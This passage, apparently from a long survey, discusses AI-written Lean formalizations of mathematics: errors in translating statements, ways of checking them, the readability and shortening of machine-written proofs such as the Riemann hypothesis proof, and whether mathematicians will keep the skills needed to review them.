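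These examples show that the code does not confirm every step of the paper. They do not show that the paper is wrong, and the three mathematicians explicitly make no claim about that. They also accept that a Lean proof shows the theorem is correct. The two departures do not matter to someone who only wants to know whether blow-up is possible under a force, but the written proof still needs a referee for anyone who wants to learn the argument or reuse Lemma 8.6.

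Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift…*, says that OpenAI presents the two proofs as identical. But OpenAI's repository describes the code only as formalizations "of the results presented in" the paper. This wording means that the results are the same, but leaves open how the code proves them. Reed's article, published on October 8, includes no reply from OpenAI. It quotes Circelli's objection that "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review."

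Astra also found the mismatch in Lemma 8.6, in 3 minutes and 24 seconds, after the three mathematicians told it which lemma they were worried about. This was easier than searching the whole paper, but it still suggests that AI systems can do some of the comparing that they fail to do while translating.

### The impossibility theorem

Bastounis and his colleagues also argue that perfect translation of the second kind is impossible. Suppose a textbook author uses a program to list polynomial equations, picks one, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which that equation has no solution in natural numbers. The definition makes sense only if such an n exists, so a faithful translator would have to translate the passage if it does and refuse if it doesn't.

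When the equations have at least nine unknowns, no program can always tell which case applies. This would be true even if the program could consult an oracle that could tell it whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing showed no program can always determine. The three mathematicians obtain even harder problems, with no upper limit on difficulty, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition. They summarize this informally by saying that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

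The theorem rules out a translator that always gives a correct yes or no but, as the three mathematicians acknowledge, allows one that sometimes reports that it cannot tell. A human translator usually cannot decide whether n exists either, and would ask the author or write "assuming that such an n exists". An AI system can do the same in Lean by adding the existence of n as an explicit assumption. This changes the text slightly, but readers can see the change and ask for a proof of the assumption before relying on anything that follows.

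The theorem also does not predict how often translations of ordinary mathematics go wrong. Authors usually have some reason to think a number exists before they define it. As with the empty set, the practical lesson is that Lean's acceptance of a definition does not show that it is meaningful. Finding out how often AI systems get this wrong requires measurement.

### Error rates in practice

Researchers have looked most closely at miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems with formal statements, used to test theorem-proving systems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems. Some were mistakes, and others were simplifications that made a problem easier. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists another version of the benchmark with its own corrections.

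The discrepancies distorted measurements of AI systems' abilities. Other researchers had reported success rates of 97% for formalizing the problems and 69% for proving them, which together suggest that systems should complete both steps for about two-thirds of the problems. When Ospanov and his colleagues required a system to read a problem, formalize it and prove what the original asked, the best result was about 36%. After they corrected the benchmark, the best result rose to 70%. These systems are now old, but the discrepancies had remained in the benchmark even though its statements had been public for years and researchers had competed over scores on them.

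AI-written statements of more advanced mathematics have done worse at least once. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations. The project used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* quotes several members of the Lean community who looked at the results. Meta's paper claimed that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent thought that the system's proven results in algebraic geometry were exactly those already in Mathlib. These forum comments are serious evidence against relying on one AI system to check another's translations, though they are not a full audit.

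Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a smaller audit, done with newer tools, of the site's own 26 Lean files, which AI agents had written. Six kernels accepted all 26. But other agents compared the files with the web pages that describe them and found 13 statements that claimed more than the files prove. They listed another 20 possible mismatches for later. In most of these, the file proves something exact about its own definition, while the page makes a claim about the real thing the definition stands for. Because AI agents both wrote the files and compared them with the pages, they may have missed misunderstandings they shared.

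None of these figures measures how often a formal statement from a current model differs in substance from the theorem its author claims it states, which is the rate that matters most. The older evidence suggests that this rate was once high. Buzzard's count of 38 in 290 covers openly incomplete formalizations, and the 13 overstatements come from one website.

### What catches a wrong statement

A short challenge file is manageable for a reader to check. It helps most when someone writes it before anyone has a proof, as with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, a benchmark for theorem-proving systems, the organizers likewise write each trusted statement once, and a system solves a problem only if Comparator accepts its proof of that statement. But a challenge file can be short because the difficult definitions are elsewhere, as in the five-line classification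 theorem.

In August 2026 Terence Tao announced a public registry that builds on such files. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, compares it to a preprint server for Lean proofs. Anyone can submit a snapshot of a code repository with a challenge file, a proof and a description in ordinary language. The registry then makes two checks:

- Comparator confirms that the code proves exactly the statements in the challenge file.
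- A language model judges whether the description appears to match those statements.

The first check is mechanical and gives the same result every time, while the second is a judgment that may vary between runs. If the same model family wrote both the description and the formal statement, the reviewing model may make the same mistakes. Tao stresses that the two checks together fall well short of human peer review, and strongly recommends that a person review a submission even if an AI agent prepares it. Palomar's main benefit may be that it puts the statement and the description side by side in public, where a specialist can object.

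Test lemmas work more like the tests that programmers write. To test a definition of "prime", one can prove in Lean that 2, 3 and 5 are prime and that 4 and 9 are not. The faulty definition with "or" passes the first three tests and fails the last two, so it is important to include things that should *not* fit. For the classification of finite simple groups, a good test would be to prove that each sporadic entry describes exactly one group, with the known number of elements (7,920 for the smallest, the Mathieu group M11). An entry loose enough to cover every finite simple group would fail this test. For a number defined as the smallest member of a set, the natural test is to prove that the set is not empty.

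Two teams can also formalize the same concept separately and prove that their versions agree. An error would then survive only if both teams had made it. They should compare definitions rather than finished theorems, because once Lean has proofs of two theorems, it is trivial to prove that each implies the other, even if one is about primes and the other about triangles. Proving that two definitions of "prime" pick out the same numbers is a real test, and the faulty definition would fail it at 4.

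People who do not read Lean can ask a second AI system to translate a formal statement back into ordinary language without showing it the original informal statement. Bastounis and his colleagues point out that somebody must then check this translation too. But a specialist in the subject can read the translation, and a surprising word may be enough to reveal a mistake.

### What would settle how far AI can vouch for statements

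The most informative experiment would test whether reviewers catch planted errors. Specialists could write correct formal statements of several hundred recent theorems, then make altered copies with a missing case, a misleading default value, a weaker hypothesis or a definition that trivializes the claim. AI and human reviewers would see the correct and altered versions in random order, along with the original papers. If an AI reviewer caught all of 300 planted errors, one could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of errors like these. It would also have to pass most of the correct statements, since a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every error too.

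Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so researchers would also need to examine statements that AI systems wrote for real use. They could start with OpenAI's 290 formalized theorems. Two specialists could independently judge whether the code for each one matches the theorem, before seeing the AI reviewers' verdicts. The most important results would be how often a reviewing model approves a statement that the specialists reject, and how often models from different companies approve the same wrong statements. If the models rarely make the same mistakes, several AI reviewers could take over much of the work, even for the 5,600 lines behind the finite simple groups. If they usually do, adding reviewers will help little and people will have to keep reading the definitions.

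## Whether people can learn from machine-written proofs

Anyone who wants to learn from a machine-written proof has to read beyond the formal statement. The code contains every idea the theorem needs, but finding one among millions of routine steps can be harder than working it out from scratch. People have learned from some machine-written proofs, nearly always after someone rewrote them. People began rewriting the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days but have not yet reached the hardest part of the argument.

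### What makes a formal proof hard to read

Length is the obvious problem, but a short formal proof can also hide its idea. Here are two proofs that 2ab is never more than a² + b²:

```lean
theorem with_names (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have square_nonneg : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  have expand : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by ring
  linarith

theorem by_search (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
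  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

Both proofs use the fact that a square is never negative. The first states that fact, multiplies out the square and shows how the two lines combine. In the second, the command `nlinarith` searches for a combination of inequalities that gives the result, and the reader sees only the hint that the author gave it. Lean accepts both proofs, and the second is shorter.

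A mathematician writing a paper groups steps into lemmas that each express one idea, names an object that keeps coming up, and tells the reader when the next page is routine. An AI system whose proof only has to pass Lean's check can skip all of this, and over thousands of pages the small losses add up. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Jay (2026) reported that only one of the more than 175,000 files in Levent Alpöge's original proof of the Riemann hypothesis contained any comments.

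Math, Inc.'s formalization of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions shows that a proof's line count has little to do with its ideas. The original proof, by Maryna Viazovska, Henry Cohn and three others, takes fewer than 20 pages in the *Annals*. The AI-written version took about 500,000 lines, and pruning cut it to 200,000. Specialists already understood the theorem, so they lost nothing, but nobody would choose to learn it from the Lean code, before or after the pruning.

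### Whether such code belongs in a shared library

People who formalize mathematics disagree about what to do with long machine-written proofs. The sphere-packing proof has 200,000 lines for a single theorem, about 8% of the size of Mathlib. The case for adding it to Mathlib is that a proof of this size contains general results on Fourier analysis and modular forms that other people will need and may otherwise have to formalize again.

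The case against adding machine-written proofs to a library such as Mathlib is that someone has to maintain them. Mathlib changes constantly, and every change can break proofs that depend on the old version. A person who knows why a proof works can usually repair it quickly. If nobody understands the code, volunteers have to repair it without knowing why it works or ask an AI system to write more code that nobody understands. Library definitions also have to work for other theorems, and a definition that an AI system wrote for one proof may be correct but so narrow that the next user has to write a new one.

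A practical compromise is to separate verifying a "one-off" result from building a library that others can reuse. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, makes this distinction. Its instructions are for mathematicians who want to check their own papers, and it gives different advice to people who want to contribute to Mathlib. The sphere-packing code can then stay in its own repository, where anyone can rerun the check, while people rewrite the generally useful parts for Mathlib.

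The risk is that the rewriting never happens. Readers of David Bessis's essay on the theorem economy have discussed a future in which formal mathematics splits into two layers. Mathlib would be the intelligible layer, and "Mathslop" would hold results known to be correct through proofs no human has understood. The AI-generated library Tau Ceti might become part of the second layer. Whether the name fits depends on whether people can use Tau Ceti's definitions without reading its proofs, as they do with Mathlib's.

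### Computer proofs before language models

Mathematicians have lived with unreadable proofs since Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed, for each arrangement, that a four-colouring of a smaller map could be extended to the whole map, so no map can need five colours.

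In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem, so belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. He imagined Martian mathematicians who accept whatever a genius called Simon tells them and write "Simon says" in their proofs in place of an argument. He thought that appealing to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of 2005 greatly strengthened that evidence but did not make the cases any easier to survey.

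People did come to understand part of the proof. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's work, gave up, and published their own version in 1997 with only 633 arrangements. Graph theorists regularly use discharging, the method that shows the list of arrangements is complete, to prove other colouring theorems. They can teach the strategy, but nobody can explain why these 633 arrangements all work except by going through them.

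The Robbins problem had a happier outcome. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to derive all the usual laws of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of an "or" make no difference. With + for "or" and n for "not", the third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, found the missing derivation after about eight days of searching. The proof was short enough to print, but its formulas were deeply nested and readers could not tell where the argument was going. Bernd Dahn published a revision for human readers in 1998, and Louis Kauffman rewrote the argument in a notation that draws a mark around whatever is negated, so that he could see the patterns. People can now follow every step, but the steps have influenced later work far less than discharging has.

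Nobody has understood the proof about Pythagorean triples in either sense. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. They split the problem into about a million cases and ran a solver for two days on 800 processors, which produced a 200-terabyte proof. Other researchers later confirmed the result with a formally verified checker.

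The possible half of this theorem is easy to check by looking at the colouring. The proof of the impossible half is a very long record of failed attempts. It contains no explanation of why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number, and it doesn't help answer the same question for three colours. There may be no reason for the limit, in which case better exposition would not help.

### What Peter Scholze learned from formalizing

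In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid" vector spaces, part of a new foundation for analysis. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still had "some small lingering doubts", according to slides from Lean's developers. A team led by Johan Commelin checked the hardest part by May 2021 and the whole theorem by July 2022, and found only minor mistakes.

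Scholze unexpectedly learned how his own proof worked. He wrote in June 2021 that when he issued the challenge, he had not understood why the argument succeeded, or why he had to leave the real numbers for a more complicated ring. As he watched the team formalize the large amount of convex geometry needed for one lemma, he realized that the key step turns a non-convex problem about the real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. Commelin also discovered that a simpler, explicit construction could replace a difficult one that the original proof had taken from the literature.

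According to the slides, the team verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it. Lean kept track of what remained to be shown, so people could work on one piece without keeping the rest in mind. Scholze called it "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

This is good evidence that formalization can teach people something, but they learned it while writing the formal proof. For eighteen months they kept asking Scholze exactly what he needed at each point, and he had to work out the answers. If an AI system had returned the finished code after a weekend, Scholze's doubts would have been settled, but he might have learned nothing else. Claude's 11-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was closer to that. To learn from autoformalization as Scholze did, someone would have to study where the machine's proof used less than the author assumed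 or took a different route.

### How to shorten a proof

The simplest way to shorten a machine-written proof is to delete the results it does not use. Every formal proof has a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each result to the results it relies on. If the main theorem relies on A and B, and B relies on C, all three must stay, but any result that none of these relies on can be deleted. A program can find every unused result without understanding the mathematics.

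Volunteers tried this on the Riemann hypothesis proof in a project called rh-trim. Jay reports that they could remove at most about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. This is unsurprising, because the import graph in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that every file except the last is imported by another. Almost everything in the proof was in use, though a more direct proof might not need it.

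Another method is to train a model to shorten proofs. Alex Gu and colleagues described the first such model, ProofOptimizer, in 2025. It was trained without human examples. The model proposed shorter versions of a proof, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and training reinforced the valid ones that cut the most length. In use, the model shortens a proof repeatedly, each time starting from the shortest valid version so far.

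| Proofs that ProofOptimizer shortened | Average cut in length |
|---|---|
| School competition problems (miniF2F) | 87% |
| Undergraduate competition problems (PutnamBench) | 57% |
| An AI system's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 49% |

The savings shrink as the problems get harder, perhaps because less of a hard proof is padding. The shorter proofs also tended to run faster in Lean and made better training data for other models. These benefits are mostly for machines. A model rewarded for brevity will replace three named steps with one call to `nlinarith`, as in the example above, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the result.

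### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On November 25, 2026, five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a complete rewrite of the proof. Claude wrote all of the code and documentation, and people suggested directions. Sernau would not give many details of the method, but said the main idea was to unroll the definitions into one long, flat proof, look for simplifications, and roll it back up into files.

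Unrolling helps because waste can be invisible within a single file. Suppose one file proves a result for every dimension with a long argument, and another file uses it only in dimension 2. Neither file contains anything unused, but once both are in the same flat proof, it is obvious that a short argument for dimension 2 would do. Some of the savings needed new mathematics. Sernau's example was a different argument that removed the need for everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem about whole numbers.

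The team released two editions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. The readable one has about 300,000, or 477,000 with comments and blank lines, and includes a navigation guide. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server. Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core machine can build the new version in an hour or two if Mathlib is already in place.

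An outsider posting as jychang said they had rewritten about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. Most of the original 17 million lines evidently reflected the way Alpöge and Claude had searched, not the difficulty of the theorem. Alpöge agreed, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". He also admitted that the 250,000-page prose version was a joke about big numbers and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, which would still take three years to read full-time at ten pages an hour.

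The edition for human readers is four times as long as the compact one. The compact edition is better for checking the proof with little effort, but people who want to learn from the proof need the extra lines. No mathematician had read either edition all the way through when the team released them.

### What people can say about the ideas

Several people have drawn maps of the proof. The most useful for a newcomer is *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an atlas on mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki's website. It divides the argument into 14 components and links 107 definitions and theorems to the Lean code. Naskręcki (2026) has also built a browser tool that lets readers trace the dependencies of other machine-checked proofs and switch between exact formulas and more readable notation.

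The atlas describes one hard estimate and two fairly standard steps that turn it into the theorem. The estimate is about a sum over prime powers. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Adding over all n up to y, let

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where γ is Euler's constant. The last two terms cancel the expected size of the sum, so G(y) measures how irregularly the primes are distributed. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G, whose height grows like y raised to the real part of the zero. If the hypothesis is true, these waves grow only like √y, and G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of the constant log 2π. A zero with real part 0.6 would produce waves that grow like y^0.6. By the time y reaches 10²⁰, that is a hundred times √y.

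The proof rules out such a zero by showing that certain combinations of these sums never rise much above √y throughout some very long stretches of numbers. An upper limit is enough, because a wave that swings far down must also swing far up. So zeta has no zeros to the right of ½. Its nontrivial zeros lie symmetrically on either side of ½, so none of them are to the left either.

The upper limit is the hard part to prove. Alpöge describes the argument as descended from one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to count the solutions of certain equations in modular arithmetic. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so if one of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

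Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing ten times at a point. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated vanishing with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain stands in for one more repeated zero. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge thinks this line alone will astonish other mathematicians.

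That much is a real idea, which a number theorist can repeat to a colleague, but no one has yet shown in full why it works outside the Lean code. Rubinstein produced a 265-page working guide within two days, with help from three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the upper limit on the prime sum and reduces that limit to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that built on Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide, but according to the abstract, the main arithmetic bound is "not derived here".

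People have therefore worked out the part that turns the estimate into the theorem, which uses methods they already knew. The new part still exists mainly as code. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians do want to find out. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, explain the proof.

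Maps of whole subject areas are less informative. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared five formal proofs and found that the Riemann proof draws on the most fields, equivalent to using 12 fields equally. When one step uses another, the two belong to different fields 29% of the time. This fits the common impression that AI systems combine distant subjects more freely than people do. But Zador, who is not a mathematician, assigned the fields automatically, and in the treemap of the same code, a similar classifier agreed with a language model only about half the time. A graph also can't explain why anyone would think of connecting a step in one field to a result in another, only show that the step depends on the result.

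### Translating a proof back into prose

Language models can also turn a formal proof into an explanation. After OpenAI's October release, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed a complaint that even experts found most of the papers hard to read. theHigherGeometer also mentioned that Claude had produced a better-written version of the Unique Games proof when someone asked for one, and wondered why OpenAI had not done the same.

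Lean checks only the code, so a model's explanation of a proof can be fluent and wrong. The model might present a routine lemma as the key idea, give a plausible but incorrect reason why a step works, or claim that an argument generalizes when it does not. The readers who could easily catch these mistakes are the ones who least need the explanation, so the validator's dilemma applies here too. It is milder because the theorem is still true, but a student may waste months relying on a bad explanation.

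Rubinstein's guide shows how to limit the damage. It lists its assumptions, the parts taken from the Lean code and the parts still to be written, so a reader knows which sentences are backed by a proof. Another option is to formalize the explanation again, sentence by sentence, which would expose false steps but not misleading emphasis.

Readers learn more from a proof when its author can answer questions. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the Riemann proof as the least digested of three new results. The proof about the Euler equations for fluids without friction came with a readable paper, and the one about the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force had a clear strategy but needed a proper write-up. Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but noted that people could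 at least ask Alpöge about it. Frank Calegari compared Alpöge to someone who has found a book in an endless library, and wrote as Persiflage that "Now the work on RH can begin".

### Results that people have digested

Some AI-made results have been much easier to learn from. On July 20, 2026, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alpöge tweeted a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture that Anthropic's model Fable had found on its own. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as

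(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant of such a map, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes near each point. Here it is 1 everywhere, and the map has an inverse made of polynomials, (x, y) → (x − y², y). The conjecture was that such an inverse exists whenever the determinant is a constant other than 0.

Terence Tao set out to understand the counterexample straight away, and he succeeded partly because it was an object rather than a long argument. A mathematician can check such a map without a proof assistant by calculating the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that it has no inverse. They can then spend all their time studying where the formulas came from and changing parts of them to see which changes make the counterexample fail. The 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis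 contained nothing as easy to experiment with.

Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function in August was harder, since it was a proof. It raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line, where the real part is ½, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the argument and wrote a concise note for experts. Reports that experts found a machine's first proof "horrendous" to read led to *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026), which is about whether one can measure the distance between such a proof and a human-style argument.

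Other people quickly took up the subject. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites Lamzouri's new proof of the two-thirds bound, from September, and a paper by Knausgård from October that raises the figure to 67.35%. The Riemann hypothesis has since made the statement about the critical line obsolete, but these papers also show something the hypothesis does not settle, that the zeros are simple, meaning that the function is not flat where it reaches zero. A second proof within weeks is a better sign of understanding than a slightly larger percentage, which can come from tuning the same calculation.

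Even with a good exposition, readers may have two proofs to understand. Phillip Engel wrote a note streamlining another of Alpöge's proofs and did the computations he needed to convince himself of the result. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the result. In Quanta Magazine, Mohammed Abouzaid said the formal version was making people confident in the statement, but the effort to digest Alpöge's proof and its connection to the formal one had "just begun".

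### How to tell whether anyone has understood

A program can calculate a proof's length, but a short proof can still be hard to understand. Zador suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. This is partly right, since nobody understands an argument they cannot hold in mind. But the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples can be compressed to a solver and a few lines describing the problem, which are enough to regenerate it, and neither shows why 7,825 is the limit. The compact Riemann proof would still be hard to understand at a tenth of its length if what remained was a list of unexplained identities.

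In his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, Tao sets a higher standard. He wants mathematicians to put less weight on being first to prove a result and more on digesting the proof, until the result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". But choosing the right proof takes judgement, and experts may disagree.

Reuse is easier to observe. If people understand an idea, they can apply it to a problem it was not designed for. They have done this with discharging but not with the Pythagorean proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the natural next problem is Dedekind zeta functions, which play the role of the Riemann zeta function for larger number systems. The release proves nothing about them, but Alpöge expects the method to extend to them. Another enormous Lean proof from Claude would show only that the model can reuse its own work.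 To show that they understand the method, people would have to correctly predict which steps carry over and which need to change.

Researchers could run the same test on a smaller scale without waiting for a breakthrough. They could take several dozen theorems that only machines have proved and write variants of each, some true and some false. One group of mathematicians would get the formal proofs and AI-written explanations, and a control group would get only the theorem statements. Both groups would then judge which variants are true and prove as many as they could, without AI help. If the first group did no better than the control group, they learned nothing useful from the explanations, however clear those seemed. If they were more confident but less accurate, the explanations did harm. A third group would get the compact proofs without explanations, to show how much shortening the proofs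 helps on its own.

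## Whether people will keep the skills that formal checking needs

Mathematicians can rely on a machine-written theorem that nobody has understood, provided some people keep the skills that a proof assistant does not replace. Nearly everyone who has those skills today also spent years proving theorems, so if AI systems take over the proving, the validator's dilemma could return a generation later.

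### What people still have to do

After a kernel has accepted a proof, people still need at least five skills.

| Skill | Example | How people learn it today |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a formal statement | Seeing that 3/2 means 1 when Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers | A short Lean course, or a project with experienced users |
| Judging a definition | Noticing that a definition of "prime" lets in every number from 2 upwards | Using the concept in examples and proofs |
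| Noticing that a result is implausible | Distrusting a ten-line proof of a famous conjecture | Trying to prove similar things and failing |
| Deciding which statements deserve proof | Choosing a problem whose answer would help with others | Reading, working with a supervisor, talking to colleagues |
| Maintaining checkers and libraries | Repairing proofs after a definition changes | Contributing code and having others review it |

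Even experts make mistakes in reading a statement, which looks like the easiest of these skills. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes an inequality that the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot had translated into Lean. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, proved it very quickly. It then emerged that the statement divided natural numbers in several places, and Lean drops the remainder in such divisions. The exponent in n^(3/2) had become 1, so for n = 100 the expression was 100 instead of 1,000. Tao blamed himself for not reviewing the translation carefully enough. He knows Lean well, so this was probably a lapse of attention, which more training would not have prevented.

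Software can catch some of these slips. Mathlib uses linters, programs that flag suspicious code. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that warns about subtracting natural numbers, where Lean makes 3 − 5 equal to 0. A similar warning about division might have prevented Tao's problem.

Maintaining a library also takes judgement. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), about a large collaboration in Lean, makes the maintainers responsible for reviewing the basic definitions and warns that having few maintainers at the start can hamper review. Contributors to the project developed a theory of free magmas, a basic algebraic construction, before realizing that Mathlib already had one. By then, switching did not seem worth the effort.

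Mathlib's code reviews protect the library and train its future maintainers. Baanen and colleagues describe them as a key way of teaching newcomers good practice. If a contributor hands the reviewer's comments to an AI system and sends back the result, the code improves but the contributor may learn very little.

### Whether the skills can be taught directly

One side holds that these skills are narrow, that people can learn them without years of proving, and that mathematics needs only a few people who have them. The best evidence comes from Mitchell Taylor, one of the three mathematicians who wrote the beginner's guide to autoformalization. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) writes that he took a colleague's Lean course in autumn 2025, missed several lectures, and was probably the worst student in the class. Once AI systems could write the code, about ten hours of teaching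 were enough for him to check confidently that they had formalized his papers correctly. His collaborator Lukas Liehr had no experience with Lean before March 2026 and was fluent within weeks.

Learning Lean used to be much harder. In *Embracing AI and Formalization*, Alper (2025) recalls finding it finicky, slow and difficult even to install, and deciding that he would never learn it alone. In 2022 he started a lab at the University of Washington where undergraduates learn Lean together and formalize basic results. The lab shows that students can learn to write formal mathematics early in their training, when they have little experience of research, but not that they can judge the definitions in a research paper.

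Taylor's ten hours don't show this either. He was a postdoctoral researcher checking statements of his own theorems, in a field he had worked in for years, so he was learning a new notation for ideas he already understood. Someone without that background could learn to read the symbols in ten hours but would have much less knowledge to check them against.

The other side argues that people develop judgement by proving things and lose it when they hand that work over. Emily Riehl told Science Friday that she is a much better mathematician than she was 20 years ago, partly because trying and failing to solve problems has given her better intuition about which approaches might work on similar ones. Braverman likewise argues that people gained the judgement they now need from years of learning to do mathematics. He also thinks that mathematicians can be a credible reference point for what matters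 only if plenty of them are actively doing mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the job to a few specialists.

The Lean community has briefly discussed this worry. In *Worry*, a thread on the community's forum, a newcomer warned in September 2025 of "enfeeblement risk" from autoformalization (Deleted User 968128, 2025). The newcomer thought that proving theorems by hand gives people insights that might fade as AI takes over, and that experts would find it hard to notice the loss in themselves. As a novice, the newcomer could also see how they "might never gain" these insights.

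Kevin Buzzard replied to the opening posts, saying that the topic did not seem related to theorem provers. Bryan Wang was more sympathetic and wrote that some people on the forum, including himself, might fully agree. He suggested that Lean teachers put more weight on organizing, maintaining and shortening code, and less on just getting a theorem proved. Another user proposed a contest to find out whether AI speeds up formalization or "only serves as a crutch", but the thread ended there.

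The argument is strongest for novices. Someone who has proved theorems for 20 years is unlikely to forget how definitions work after a year of using AI, but a student who starts now may never learn. The success of people who check proofs today is therefore weak evidence about the future, because they all trained before AI could do the work for them.

But Wang's suggestion points to a weakness in the argument. Shortening a proof, reorganizing a library and working out examples also force people to think hard about definitions. This effort may be what builds judgement, whether or not the person discovers any new proofs. Today it is almost impossible to separate the effect of this effort from that of discovering proofs, because people with good judgement have usually done both.

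### What evidence there is from mathematics

Nobody seems to know how many people can review formal definitions. The nearest figure is Mathlib's 700 or so contributors. If they were spread evenly over the 63 main subjects in the standard classification of mathematics, there would be about 11 per subject. This is only a rough guide, because the true spread is uneven, some contributors mainly write software, and people like Taylor can read formal statements in their own field without contributing to Mathlib. Still, the number of people who know both Lean and a particular specialty must often be tiny. That would help explain why nobody is known to have checked the sporadic groups in Axiom's classification.

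Braverman estimates that about 8,000 people do academic research in mathematics in the US. If they can all learn to read Lean in ten hours, there are enough readers for now. A shortage would come later if fewer people learned the mathematics that readers also need.

AI systems already do some reviewing, as in the Palomar registry, and many mathematicians use models to check their own drafts. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving a model's promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. He does not treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. The final reading still requires a mathematician who can find a mistake that several models missed.

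In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. He also compares the results of looking for counterexamples in preprints from before and after the start of August 2026.

| Worst problem found | Before August 2026 (656 papers) | August–September 2026 (137 papers) |
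|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| A literal gap, though the intent is clear | 28% | 22% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 6% | 1% |

The newer papers are clearly cleaner, though the bottom-right figure is based on only two papers and the two groups may differ in other ways. If AI review is responsible, it is good for the literature, but it also makes a loss of skill harder to see. A preprint without mistakes used to be some evidence that its authors could find mistakes, and now it may only show that they used a good model.

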